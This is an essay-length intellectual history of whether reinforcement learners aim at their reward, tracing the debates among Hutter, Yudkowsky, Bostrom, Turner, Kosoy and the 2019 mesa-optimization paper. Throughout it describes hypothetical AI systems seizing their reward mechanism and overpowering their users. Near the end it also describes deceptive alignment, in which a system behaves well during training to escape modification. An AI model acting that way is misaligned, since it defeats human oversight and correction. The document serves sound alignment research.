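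But the same footnote excludes these programs from the argument for catastrophe. Muehlhauser and Helm thought that today's reinforcement learners might never become superintelligent, because they don't model themselves and therefore can't protect or improve their own hardware. The advanced AI they had in mind would have a utility function that assigns value to states of the world. Their main example is a "Golem Genie" that has great power but no common sense, and enforces whatever moral theory people give it. A genie told to maximize pleasure might fill the universe with tiny minds, each repeating one pleasant experience forever. This argument doesn't depend on any premise about reinforcement learning, and removing both notes wouldn't weaken it.

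One of the designs they cited was Hibbard's. By 2012 he had moved on from rewarding machines for human happiness to "model-based utility functions", which an agent calculates from its internal model of the environment. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he compares such an agent to a person who avoids drugs to protect the health and relationships he cares about now. The model has to be accurate, but Hibbard thought an agent with a bad model would fail in simpler ways first, like someone who shoots himself after mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

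In both cases the designer chooses the form of the goal, and training does not have to produce it. These writers wanted that kind of AI, but did not necessarily expect it to arrive first. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a participant explaining MIRI's turn to technical research said that the easiest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and contrasted this with what people would build if they thought about safety from the beginning. If the kluge came first and included reinforcement learning, what goals reinforcement learners have would matter a great deal, and writers could no longer set the question aside in a footnote.

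### What Hutter did or did not concede

In 2012, Yudkowsky brought AIXI into a better-known dispute, with Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had criticized the institute's work and suggested that AI could be built as a tool instead of an agent. Yudkowsky replied that Hutter had specified AIXI so precisely that, after talking to people at the institute, Hutter realized it "would kill off its users and seize control of its reward button".

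A LessWrong user asked Hutter about this and posted his answer: "I never said that. These are mainly open questions." Yudkowsky agreed that the denial should be public. He said he might have misremembered, or Hutter might have changed his mind and forgotten. He recalled Hutter responding to the problem with an equation for a variant of AIXI that discounts the future very steeply. That agent would keep pressing its button as long as it expected no disturbance in the next five seconds. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had worked at the institute, remembered overhearing a similar conversation, but with Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher.

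Hutter had already written in his book on AIXI that it might hack into its reward feedback, but would probably resist doing so because this was unlikely to help its long-term survival, just as most people avoid hard drugs. Ring and Orseau's paper undermines the comparison. Their reinforcement learning agent can fix its reward at the maximum and still reason and observe the world, so it can wirehead and still look after its survival.

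By 2016 Hutter had accepted a good part of the argument. He and Tom Everitt wrote in *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning* that reinforcement learning does not work well for generally intelligent agents, because they have an incentive "to shortcut the reward sensor for maximum reward". In their alternative, the agent treats reward as information about an unknown utility function, and a constraint on its actions removes the incentive to tamper with the signal. They did not repeat the claim about killing users. Their warning was also about an incentive that any system that maximizes reward would have. It does not show that training produces such a system.

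Yudkowsky's disputed sentence is only about AIXI, so it isn't evidence of what he expected from trained systems. The same is true of the older argument that the LessWrong wiki page *Delusion Box* credits to him, in which AIXI gains control of its reward channel and therefore doesn't do what its users tried to train it to do.

### An argument on LessWrong in 2013

Commenters on a 2013 LessWrong essay distinguished much less clearly between AIXI and trained systems. The essay argued that a superintelligence could know exactly what its makers meant and still not care. One commenter used the reward button as an example of a design that works only while the AI is too weak to outwit people. As the AI grew stronger, the commenter wrote, it would have a motive to claim that the button had taught it to be moral. Later it would turn all available matter into "reward-button circuitry". In 2003 Hibbard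 had defended reinforcement by arguing that simple rewards grow into real care, and the commenter rejected that claim.

Another commenter argued that training would prevent such disasters. Developers would reward an AI for working out what they meant, and punish it for surprising them, long before it became powerful. If they asked for a sweater and it knitted the smallest one possible, they would never trust it with a superintelligence's work. The reply was that the AI would have learned to avoid whatever made humans type "Bad AI!", and could stop them from typing once it was strong enough. The reply added that "AIXI-ish devices" would "of course" wipe out their users and take their own reward buttons as soon as they safely could.

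In this reply, AIXI clearly stands in for a trained system. People had shaped the AI under discussion with rewards and punishments for its whole life. The commenter assumed that it had learned to aim at avoiding the punishment signal, then predicted its behavior from AIXI's, without arguing that training would produce that aim rather than, say, a dislike of surprising people. The comment contains no hedges, though a forum comment is a weaker commitment than a published paper.

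The commenter who had defended training conceded the point for AIXI but denied it for "most realistic training methods". The commenter argued that an AI would form an early idea of its reward as doing what humans want. It would then judge every new plan by that idea, and so reject pressing the button. Training would leave the AI stuck in a local minimum, which the commenter considered exactly what people should want.

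Another critic described the mechanism in more detail. Suppose an AI controls a robotic arm, and people press a button to reward it for writing prime numbers on a blackboard. Training builds a model that covers the arm's movement, the chalk marks and a test for primes. The AI then chooses the actions that this model scores highest. Pressing the reward button puts no prime on the board, so the model gives that action no credit. The critic concluded that the learning procedure and the model it builds are two separate algorithms. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, published nine years later, rests on the same distinction.

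The critic's opponent pointed out that the AI would keep learning. If its arm ever bumped into the button, the algorithm would raise the value of that situation and of those that led to it. A capable agent would also explore, because unknown places might hold more reward, and an AI able to edit itself would find out about the button anyway. The critic agreed that an accidental press would have this effect, but doubted that the AI would predict it. Even if the AI did, it would see that touching the button was likely to change what it valued. Because it still valued primes, it would avoid the button, and might even ask people not to force its arm onto it.

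The critic's AI is a planner, so this argument applies beyond the model-free methods that Turner's essay covers. The planner chooses actions by predicted reward, so much depends on what its learned model contains. As long as every rewarded action in its experience produced a prime, "primes bring reward" and "button presses bring reward" fit the data equally well, like the two rules for smiles in Yudkowsky's 2006 example. The critic expected the AI to learn the first because, "not being superhuman", it would not form a good model of the operator and the button. That assumption is reasonable for the systems of 2013 but much harder to defend for a superintelligence, which was the subject of the dispute.

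Other LessWrong comments applied the conclusion to reinforcement learning in general. In one discussion from this period, a participant wrote that the button problem "is exactly why we consider reinforcement learners Unfriendly". In the participant's example, the AI would get a janitor to tape the button down, then stop anyone from removing the tape. After critics objected that an agent able to rewrite its reward function would destroy its own ability to plan, the same participant decided that rogue reinforcement learners were "dead easy to kill", and later limited this claim to current ones. The participant had changed position on how dangerous a reward seeker would be, but never questioned whether a reinforcement learner would seek reward.

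### Loosemore's complaint

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher and long-standing critic of these scenarios, thought their defenders relied on reinforcement learning without admitting it. He had argued in a 2014 symposium paper that the dangers were easy to fix. In Steve Omohundro's account, for example, an AI with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and protect itself. Loosemore wanted programmers to add a top-level goal limiting how far such instrumental goals could override the others. He said that whenever he proposed this, his opponents changed the scenario and told him the AI had developed through reinforcement learning, so nobody had programmed its control mechanism. He called this response "utterly universal" and named two people who had given it: Dewey, whom he had spoken to at Stanford, and Omohundro, though he wasn't sure how long Omohundro had kept to it.

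Another forum member replied that the main texts did not need reinforcement learning, and could not think of any mention of it in Omohundro's paper, Yudkowsky's work on the economics of an intelligence explosion or Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's book does mention it, and says that a reinforcement learner may seize its reward signal. But the member was right that Omohundro's argument does not need reinforcement learning, since it starts from an AI that already has a goal and works the same way wherever the goal came from.

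Loosemore's evidence was his memory of conversations, which cannot show what the texts contained. Even if he remembered correctly, the reply he kept hearing was about what sets an AI's goals. Someone can say that training, not a programmer, determines those goals and still expect the trained system to want something other than reward. Dewey may well have meant that it would want reward, since he had said so in his 2011 abstract. Either way, the reply is a good answer to Loosemore's proposal, because programmers cannot simply write a top-level goal into a system whose goals come from training.

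## Bostrom's "Superintelligence" and the dispute over what it meant

Turner's most direct accusation is against Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In it, Bostrom weighs eight ways of giving an AI its goals, and calls reinforcement learning unpromising because he expects it to lead to wireheading. In a 2024 essay, Turner called this "nonsense". Bostrom's defenders replied that he and Turner had different kinds of systems in mind, and some added that Bostrom was right about any system that plans.

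### What Bostrom wrote about reward

In chapter 8 of the book, Bostrom treats reward as a goal that programmers choose. He imagines people giving a superintelligence a series of harmless-sounding goals, each of which it satisfies in a way nobody intended. Told to make people smile, it paralyzes their faces into a permanent grin. Another goal is to maximize future reward, which is appealing because programmers already know how to code it. An AI with this goal would behave well as long as its trainers controlled the reward. Once it was powerful enough to overrule them, it would seize the reward mechanism and hold the signal at its maximum.

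Bostrom doesn't expect such an AI to lose interest in the world afterwards. Even a drug addict takes steps to secure a supply, and an AI that cared only about reward could always build another backup system, or more computers to search for new threats. Ring and Orseau had reached a similar conclusion about survival in 2011. The argument is sound, but Bostrom says the AI values only its reward signal "by assumption", so this chapter, like the theorems about AIXI, doesn't predict the result of training.

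Chapter 12 is about how an AI comes to have its goals, and it treats reinforcement learning as a training method. Bostrom explains that the algorithm often builds up an evaluation function, which estimates how good each situation or action is. A backgammon program, for example, gradually learns to rate board positions. Bostrom argues that such a program learns only how useful each position is for getting reward, not what to value. He writes that "insofar as" a reinforcement learner has a final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake, that goal "remains constant: to maximize future reward". He concludes that wireheading is "a likely outcome" in any reinforcement learner whose model of the world is good enough to suggest it.

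In the next paragraph, Bostrom writes that a safe AI could still use reinforcement learning, as long as a motivation system not built around maximizing reward stayed in charge. The designers would then need another way to give that system its values.

A boxed passage later in the chapter defines an optimal reinforcement learner by a formula. In slightly simplified notation, its action at step k is

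y = arg max Σ (r_k + … + r_m) · P(future | history, y)

Under this rule, the agent takes the action with the highest expected total reward, here up to the end of its life at step m. AIXI uses the same rule, with its own way of weighting the possibilities.

An invented example shows why Bostrom thinks an agent's strength matters. Suppose the agent has 100 steps left and honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step, or 60 in all. Tampering with the reward takes 10 steps that earn nothing. If it succeeds, the agent gets 1 for each of the remaining 90 steps, and if it fails, people switch the agent off. A weak agent with a 10 percent chance of success expects 9 from tampering, so it works honestly. A strong agent with the same goal and a 90 percent chance expects 81, so it tampers. Tampering becomes the better choice when the chance of success exceeds 60/90, or about 67 percent. Bostrom calls people's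 relationship with a reinforcement learner "fundamentally antagonistic" for this reason.

The passage Turner attacked comes from a table that sums up the chapter (page 207 of the first edition, page 253 of a later one). Bostrom writes there that reinforcement learning methods "typically involve creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". He adds that this inherently tends to produce wireheading as the system becomes more intelligent, and that reinforcement learning "therefore looks unpromising".

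### How much the hedges cover

Bostrom wrote in his preface that he had placed every "might" and "probably" in the book deliberately, so his qualifiers deserve a close reading. "Insofar as" leaves open whether a reinforcement learner has a final goal. The trash robot from the start of this history, whose mind is two numbers, arguably has none, in which case Bostrom's sentence would not apply to it.

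Bostrom's sentence specifies what the goal is when a system has one. Mikulik's maze agent could have learned to pursue doors or red things, but on Bostrom's account it could not pursue either for its own sake. For systems that have goals, the sentence therefore contradicts even the weak claim that training on a reward does not guarantee that a system will pursue it.

The table is more cautious. The word "typically" allows exceptions, so the table is consistent with the weak claim, but it contradicts the strong one. "Likely" and "tendency" qualify only the prediction of wireheading, not the statement about the goal.

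One alignment researcher who joined the 2024 argument thought Bostrom had slipped from "optimized for reward" to "optimal for reward". The boxed passage supports this. Its formula defines an *optimal* reinforcement learner, but in the discussion below it Bostrom draws conclusions about reinforcement learners in general. An agent that is optimal for reward will tamper when tampering yields more reward than honest work, but the formula can't show that training produces such an agent.

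Early readers dropped Bostrom's hedges. *Superintelligence 20*, the notes of an online reading group that worked through the book in early 2015, describes reinforcement learning as a process in which a machine receives a reward signal and "tries to maximize the reward signal". The group argued at length about the computer scientist Ernest Davis's objection that an AI able to understand human morality could simply be told to follow it, but nobody in the discussion questioned the description of reinforcement learning.

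### Turner's charge

Turner objected that the table misdescribes what reward does. In the most useful modern methods, he wrote, reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network, as it does in the REINFORCE formula. He added that nobody had used reinforcement learning to train an artificial system that intentionally seeks to maximize reward. He did not blame Bostrom personally, since pioneering books get things wrong, but he thought the field had lost tens of thousands of hours of research to the error. These included thousands of his own hours, spent proving theorems about why optimal agents tend to seek power.

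Turner guessed that the error began as a figure of speech. He suggested that control engineers in the 1950s reasonably talked about minimizing cost, reinforcement learning researchers later talked about maximizing reward, and Bostrom repeated the phrase. But Bostrom probably took more from Daniel Dewey's formal work than from a careless phrase in a textbook. Dewey's 2011 paper had already claimed that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is reward, and it proposed a "value learner" as the remedy. Bostrom thanks Dewey in the book for detailed comments, and he turns to the value learner after rejecting the reinforcement learner in the boxed passage.

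Turner also charged that Bostrom had dismissed methods that developers later used to align their models, and so had "perfectly" predicted the reverse of what turned out to be promising. One such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a language model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to score well with that network. Turner wrote that without this method there would have been no GPT-4 as we know it.

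Part of this is fair, because Bostrom did consider reinforcement learning a poor way to instill values, and developers now use it for something close to that purpose. His exception for a different motivation system is only a partial defense, since developers use reinforcement to change what a language model is inclined to do. A defender could still argue that the model gets most of its human-like behavior from imitating text, and that reinforcement only steers what is already there.

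The charge of a failed prediction is weaker, because Bostrom was writing about superintelligence. He said that wireheading "need not be a problem" in weak agents, since people can keep them away from the reward channel and reward them only for agreeable behavior. So he would have expected a well-behaved chatbot in 2023 whether or not he was right about what comes later. The success of human feedback counts against his pessimism about the method only to the extent that the models are strong enough to behave otherwise. It is also weak evidence about the models' goals, since an AI that sought reward and one that sincerely wanted to help would both please their raters.

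### Backgammon and the choice of algorithm

One defense of Bostrom is that Turner was thinking of the wrong algorithm. A commenter on Turner's essay pointed out that Bostrom had specified methods that learn an evaluation function, which REINFORCE does not. Bostrom's example was backgammon, where a program called TD-Gammon had become famous in the 1990s.

A program of this kind rates each position by its estimated chance of winning, and on each turn it plays the move that leads to the best-rated position. It learns from the difference between successive ratings. Suppose it rates its position at 0.50, and after the next exchange of moves it rates the new position at 0.60. With a step size of 0.1, it raises its rating of the earlier position to

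0.50 + 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.51

When the game ends, the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) replaces the later rating. Over many games, information about the results spreads back to earlier and earlier positions.

"Seeks to maximize a reward signal" describes this program much better than the trash robot, because the program chooses every move by comparing predictions of reward. Methods that learned evaluations were also prominent when Bostrom wrote, including the one used in DeepMind's 2013 program for playing Atari games.

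But this defense shows only that the program acts on its own ratings. TD-Gammon rates only backgammon positions, so it can't consider tampering. A more capable agent might consider it, and would then have to rate a situation it had never been in. Bostrom describes learning as producing "increasingly accurate estimates" of what leads to reward, and an accurate estimate would give tampering a high rating. But experience makes the ratings accurate only for the kinds of situation the agent has met. We can't tell from a record of honest wins how the agent would rate tampering, just as we couldn't tell from the robot arm's record of rewarded primes in the 2013 argument on LessWrong.

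Bostrom also did not limit his conclusion to methods that use an evaluation function. He wrote that the algorithm "often" involves one, but that wireheading is likely in "any" reinforcement learner with a good enough model of the world. He could have known about policy-gradient methods, because Williams had published one, REINFORCE, 22 years earlier.

The boxed passage weakens the defense further because it covers "actor–critic" systems. Bostrom describes an actor that chooses its actions to minimize a separate critic's disapproval. He says that a clever enough actor might alter or remove the critic, "much like a dictator who dissolves the parliament". In most real actor–critic systems, including PPO as developers usually build it, the critic predicts the reward, and its prediction serves as the baseline b in an update made after the actor has acted. After training, engineers can delete the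 critic without changing the actor's behavior. An actor might still come to care about the critic's approval, but the design doesn't give it that goal. Turner is therefore right about the mathematics here, and Bostrom's error concerns the same family of methods that developers later used on language models.

### Kosoy's defense

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, defended the book by arguing that it was about a system that learns online (that is, while in use) and pursues long-term consequences. She argued that there are good reasons to study such a system, because people would want an AI with these abilities to protect them from other dangerous AI. Language models trained on human ratings don't obviously fit this description. Kosoy answered that newer models had already moved beyond that method, because developers also train them by reinforcement on their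 chains of reasoning, and that later models might differ even more.

This reading is faithful to the boxed formula, in which the agent takes account of each new observation and adds up reward until the end of its life. Online learning also makes the prediction more plausible, because an agent that is still learning could find a reward button years later and get into the habit of pressing it.

The other condition, that the system "pursues long-term consequences", is ambiguous. If it means long-term reward, the defense relies on the claim Turner disputes. If it means long-term consequences of any kind, the system might spend decades pursuing something other than reward. Such a system could be very dangerous, but it would not be the one Bostrom described.

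Kosoy answered the objection that real training falls short of the ideal. She argued that researchers design these algorithms to maximize reward, and that if the algorithms would produce a dangerous AI when they work perfectly, their imperfections are unlikely to make the AI safe. She compared hoping otherwise to expecting a rocket to reach the moon because of the errors in our equations of orbital mechanics.

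Another commenter thought that wireheading might be a real exception. An AI might never discover by chance how to hack its reward, and by the time it could work out how, it might refuse in order to protect the goals it already had, as the critic in 2013 expected of the AI with the robot arm. In that case, the AI's failure to learn to pursue its reward would cancel out the designers' mistake of choosing a reward it could hack.

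Kosoy doubted this because learning algorithms tend to prefer the simpler of two goals that fit the data. A reward that designers can compute may match what they want throughout training and diverge from it later, and "make these bits of the input large" is a much simpler goal than satisfying human preferences. This is a better argument for Bostrom's conclusion than any in his book, but it depends on the reward being part of the input. It is part of the input under Bostrom's definition, in which reward consists of "specially designated percepts". In ordinary policy-gradient training, however, only the learning algorithm receives the reward, not the network. A network could still form an idea of reward from what it reads or infers, but a goal based on that idea would be less simple to represent than one based on bits in its input.

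Kosoy also replied that an AI which avoided wireheading would probably end up with some other goal that was equally bad. That may well be true, and it supports Bostrom's general pessimism, but it doesn't support his statement that a reinforcement learner's goal is always reward, because Kosoy's point holds equally if that statement is false.

### AlphaZero

Other critics of Turner argued that planners do maximize reward. One of them distinguished direct optimization, in which a system works out the best action each time, from amortized optimization, in which it relies on habits that have led to high reward in the past. He expected advanced AI to use direct optimization more and more, and thought most of the danger lay there. Turner had already added the note restricting *Reward is not the optimization target* to model-free methods, but he did not restrict his charge against Bostrom in the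 same way. A commenter mocked Turner for treating planners as annoying exceptions, citing AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network suggests promising moves and estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. To choose a move, the program repeats three steps many times:

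1. It follows a line of play from the current position, preferring moves that have scored well so far and promising moves that it has not yet explored much.
2. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates the result. If the game is over, the rules supply the actual result instead.
3. The program carries this number back along the line and includes it in the average score of each move.

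It then plays the move that it has explored most. After the game, the network updates its estimates using the final result, and its move suggestions using how much the search explored each move. Reward is therefore used both to train the network after each game and to score any finished game that the search reaches.

Turner and the commenter disagreed about which part determines what the whole program pursues. The commenter argued that a search that runs long enough reaches the end of every line and replaces all the network's guesses with actual results. The network is then only a cache of approximate answers that saves time. The commenter also pointed out that such programs give up pieces or territory to make the win safer when they are ahead, and take big risks when they are behind. This makes sense for a system that is rewarded for winning, regardless of the margin.

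Turner replied that the search relies mostly on the network. If the network has learned to value something that correlated with past reward, such as capturing pieces, a search that uses its estimates will look for captures. He said he would agree with the commenter if most of the program's power came from searching on the reward itself, but in AlphaZero it does not.

An invented position shows how both could be right. The program can capture a queen, which the network rates at 0.8, or make a quiet move, which it rates at 0.1. In fact the capture loses by force. Suppose that 1,000 lines pass through the capture, and that only 10 of them reach the end of the game, each with a score of −1. The average is

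(990 × 0.8 − 10 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.782

and the program captures the queen. If 900 of the lines reached the end, the average would be −0.82, and the program would choose the quiet move. Near the end of a game, the search often does reach actual results. In the middle of a chess game, with about 35 legal moves in each position, looking at every line only ten moves deep (counting each player's move separately) would mean examining almost 3 quadrillion positions. Most of the scores are therefore the network's estimates.

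The commenter is right about what happens with unlimited search, and that further training corrects many of the network's errors. Turner is right that the network's judgment matters a great deal at any realistic search depth. They also used "reward" differently. Turner listed winning and capturing pieces as things AlphaZero might care about instead of reward, while the commenter considered pursuing wins to be pursuing reward, because the score records only wins.

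The AlphaZero example supports Bostrom less than his defenders suggest. AlphaZero's search includes the board and the rules of the game but not the computer that stores the score, so the program can't plan to tamper with the score, however long it searches. Engineers wrote its reward as a function of the position, and if they changed the function so that certain losses counted as +1, the program would search for those losses. Bostrom's reinforcement learner, by contrast, tries to maximize a signal it expects to receive. AlphaZero is closer to another design in his boxed passage, an agent that scores possible worlds directly, which he introduced as a way to avoid wireheading.

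MuZero, a later DeepMind program, is closer to what Bostrom described, because it learns to predict rewards and uses the predictions to plan. But the argument about unlimited search doesn't apply in the same way, because a deeper search would bring MuZero closer to the best plan according to its learned model, and that model might be wrong about a kind of reward MuZero has never received. Defenders of the book also mentioned DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and practices inside it. But when DreamerV3 acts, it follows a policy trained on that practice and does not search ahead.

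Planning is enough to make a system wirehead if its model includes the physical source of its reward and correctly predicts what tampering would do, and if it ranks plans by the reward it will receive. Bostrom's prediction is right about such a system. He assumed that greater intelligence would bring about all of these conditions. Greater intelligence would probably make the system's model accurate, but how a system ranks its plans depends on its design and training.

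### What the book's argument needed

None of these defenses makes the table correct about reinforcement learning in general. The backgammon point makes "seeks to maximize" reasonable for learners that act on predicted reward, and Kosoy's reading makes the whole passage correct for an idealized agent that plans for reward over its lifetime. But systems trained by policy gradients may or may not become reward seekers, and Bostrom gave no argument that they would. He also described goals in universal terms, when a more limited claim would have been easy to defend.

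Bostrom's case for catastrophe doesn't depend on the passage. In chapter 8, the AI that turns the planet into paperclips and the AI that makes people smile don't need a reward signal. Without the book's sentences about reinforcement learning, these arguments would still lead to the same conclusion for an AI that already has such a goal. But the book would lose its reason for ranking reinforcement learning below other ways of giving an AI its values.

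Bostrom had already described something closer to Turner's view of training in a section on "associative value accretion". He suggests that people start life with a few simple preferences and a disposition to acquire more from experience. For example, someone who falls in love comes to care about the other person's well-being for its own sake, and would have cared about somebody else's if the two had never met. Bostrom writes that engineers might try to build an AI that acquires values this way, but that a poor imitation of the human mechanism could generalize differently and give the AI goals nobody intended.

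That warning doesn't depend on assuming that the AI will want reward. Bostrom also judged value accretion less harshly than reinforcement learning, calling for more research into how difficult it would be. If reinforcement can build values of this kind, as Hibbard had argued in 2003 and Turner argued later, Bostrom should have judged both methods the same way. He treated them separately, and the sentence Turner quoted from the later edition is unchanged from the first.

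## The 2019 mesa-optimization paper

Bostrom wrote in 2014 that if a reinforcement learner has a final goal, that goal is future reward. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues treated it as an open question whether a trained system would have a goal at all, and whether any goal it had would match the reward used to train it. MIRI supported the research, and Mikulik, who wrote *Utility ≠ Reward* later that year, was one of the five authors. When Turner's essay appeared in 2022, two of Mikulik's co-authors replied that their paper already contained its main point.

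### Two optimizers and two objectives

The paper defines an optimizer by its internal workings, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A training algorithm is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. The authors call the training algorithm the base optimizer and its objective the base objective.

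Sometimes the network that training produces is an optimizer too. It might predict the results of several plans, for instance, and carry out the one it ranks highest. Such a network is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the standard it uses to rank plans is its mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is "generally the expected return", or total reward. Nobody chooses the mesa-objective, which is whatever training happened to find that worked. In symbols:

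θ* = arg max E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Training searches for the parameters θ whose policy π_θ scores best on the base objective. If we assume that the network optimizes perfectly, π_θ is also the policy that scores best on the mesa-objective contained in θ. Because training evaluates only the policy, it doesn't select between mesa-objectives that lead to the same behavior.

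This gives programmers two problems. Outer alignment means making the base objective match what they intend, and inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

Inner alignment is a problem only if training produces mesa-optimizers, and the authors thought this would depend on the task. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network that plays it has no need to search. Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to argue that varied tasks favor search. Suppose that a task comes in N versions, each of which needs a different policy. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. It can spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure that contributes x bits in every version, but it has to spread the rest across all N versions. The best choice of x maximizes

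(P − f(x))/N + x

Let P be 1,000 and, for illustration, let f(x) be √x. The best x is then N²/4. With 2 versions of the task, search contributes 1 bit out of about 500 per version. With 40 versions, it contributes 20 bits out of 35. "Risks from Learned Optimization" says that the model rests on many questionable assumptions. It also says that the systems of 2019 certainly did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, but that whether future systems might was "unknown".

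### A robot that counts its sweeps

A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if its objective matches the base objective in new situations as well as familiar ones. It is pseudo-aligned if the two match on the training data but differ elsewhere, as they do for the maze agent that learned to seek red things instead of doors.

The paper also describes a cleaning robot whose objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot works for an hour, a sweep takes a minute, and training rewards it for every minute the floor stays clean. During training, the dust goes into a sealed bin, so the robot sweeps once and stops. A robot whose objective was a clean floor would do the same, and both would earn nearly the maximum reward.

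After training, someone gives the robot a bin that opens. The robot now sweeps up the dust in one minute and scatters it again in the next. In an hour it sweeps a dusty floor 30 times instead of once, and the floor never stays clean for more than a minute. By Turner's definition it isn't a reward optimizer, since it gives up reward to sweep more.

The paper calls this side-effect alignment, because the clean floor was a side effect of the robot pursuing its goal. In instrumental alignment, cleaning the floor is a means to the robot's goal. A robot that aims to fill its vacuum cleaner with dust will clean floors until it discovers that it can use the soil from a potted plant instead. Both are forms of proxy alignment, in which a system pursues a stand-in for the base objective.

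"Risks from Learned Optimization" lists two other ways a system can be pseudo-aligned. In approximate alignment, the network cannot represent the base objective exactly, so its own objective is only close to it. In suboptimality alignment, the system behaves well because of a mistake. For example, a robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist might clean because it believes it is destroying the dirt. It would stop cleaning once it learned otherwise.

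### How confident the authors were

Hubinger and colleagues call their work "still only speculative" and give no overall probability. But they do make a claim about what a mesa-optimizer will pursue if training produces one. Where the training environment can't distinguish between many objectives, they write, "most mesa-optimizers that do well on the base objective will be pseudo-aligned", since only one of those objectives is the right one.

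Richer data might not help, because training selects systems by what they do. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and that the reward is for the lamp. A system that aims to press the button and one that aims to light the lamp will behave identically, so training won't favor either. This is true even though these data, unlike the pictures in Yudkowsky's smile example, do separate the two objectives, because the reward comes when the lamp lights up and not when the system presses the button.

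Proxies also take less computation to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain just avoids it. Hubinger and colleagues also expected that several pseudo-aligned objectives would usually be simpler than any robustly aligned one, because there are more pseudo-aligned objectives.

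Counting the objectives that fit is a poor guide to how probable each one is, because training doesn't pick among them at random. Kosoy's point in defense of Bostrom, that training may favor a simple goal such as a high reward signal, applies here too. "Risks from Learned Optimization" did not consider that goal separately, so its argument gives no reason to think that goal less likely than any other that fits.

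"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes some ways to make a match more likely. Programmers could train a model to predict reward and build in a planner that uses its predictions, though the predictions might still be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Programmers could also look for environments in which each rival objective earns less than the base objective. The paper suggests this would be very difficult when the base objective is complicated, because the number of simpler rivals grows exponentially with the base objective's length. It also suggests that a system might start with proxies and become better aligned as training goes on.

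In the paper, pursuit of the base objective is therefore possible but, by default, the less likely outcome. This goes beyond the weak claim. It also comes close to the strong claim if "reward" means the task that the reward function describes, though the argument covers only systems that search and is hedged at nearly every step.

### When a system knows what training rewards

"Risks from Learned Optimization" says that with enough varied training, a mesa-optimizer would probably have to represent the base objective fully to keep scoring well. It describes two ways this could happen, a distinction it credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In internalization, training adjusts the system's own objective until it matches the base objective. In modeling, the system learns what training rewards the same way it learns other facts about the world, but keeps a different objective.

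A system that models the base objective may have a reason to pursue it during training. In the paper's example, a robot moves around a grid for five episodes, the first two of which are training. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible, and it knows how its training works. If it goes to B during training, the training algorithm changes its objective to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its objective and can go to B in the other three.

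The authors called this deceptive alignment. It requires a system that has an objective extending past the next parameter update, knows what training is selecting for, and expects the threat of modification to end eventually. They described it as "hypothetical", but thought it was more likely than robust alignment in systems that met all three conditions, because training exerts little pressure to change the objective of a system that already behaves perfectly.

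During training, this robot looks like a reward seeker because it works out what earns reward and does it. But it seeks reward only to protect its real goal, and it loses interest in reward once training ends. A powerful AI of this kind could cause a catastrophe without wanting reward for its own sake. This 2019 case for AI risk, which is about trained systems, therefore doesn't depend on Bostrom's claim about reinforcement learners.

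Modeling can also lead to what the paper calls corrigible alignment, in which training changes the system's objective to point to the system's own model of the base objective. In effect, the system's goal becomes whatever training selects for. This is the closest Hubinger and colleagues come to describing a reward seeker. They classify it as robustly aligned, but note that the base objective may not be what the programmers intended.

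Whether a wireheading agent would count as aligned depends on the base objective, which is expected return in the paper's general definition but reaching a door in its maze example. Suppose an agent seizes the computer that records its reward and sets the number to the maximum. Inner alignment has succeeded completely if the base objective is the recorded number, but has failed if the base objective is reaching doors. The paper never discusses wireheading, so this conflict does not arise in it.

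### What Turner added

Hubinger and colleagues state the weak claim plainly and apply it explicitly to reinforcement learning. Their paper lacks most of the account of reinforcement on which Turner based the strong claim in *Reward is not the optimization target*. They call reward an objective throughout, and they describe training as a search for systems that score well on it.

These descriptions can lead to different predictions. A search for the highest-scoring policy would select a trash robot that presses its reward button, whereas reinforcement can't strengthen button-pressing if the robot never tries it. The paper mentions exploration by the learner only in passing, to note that a system would be unlikely to discover through exploration that the threat of modification can end.

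One passage does come close to Turner's view. "Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that when training proceeds by small adjustments, the value of a new component depends on what the network can already do, so components that work without much support tend to develop first. The paper uses this to explain why a system might learn proxies before the base objective.

### Optimization daemons

Hubinger and colleagues did not present the whole idea as new. In a footnote, they wrote that earlier work had often centered on "optimization daemons" and cited a page Yudkowsky had written for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates that page to "probably" 2016 and traces a similar idea to a December 2003 mailing list message by Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to these discussions.

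Arbital's *Optimization daemons* begins with the general principle that strong optimization pressure on a system can turn it into an optimizer. Its main example is humans, as "daemons" of natural selection. This principle is a form of the weak claim, and Yudkowsky applied it to machines about six years before Turner's essay. The page is therefore better evidence for the "we always said this" reply than anything in his 2007 essays, which were about organisms.

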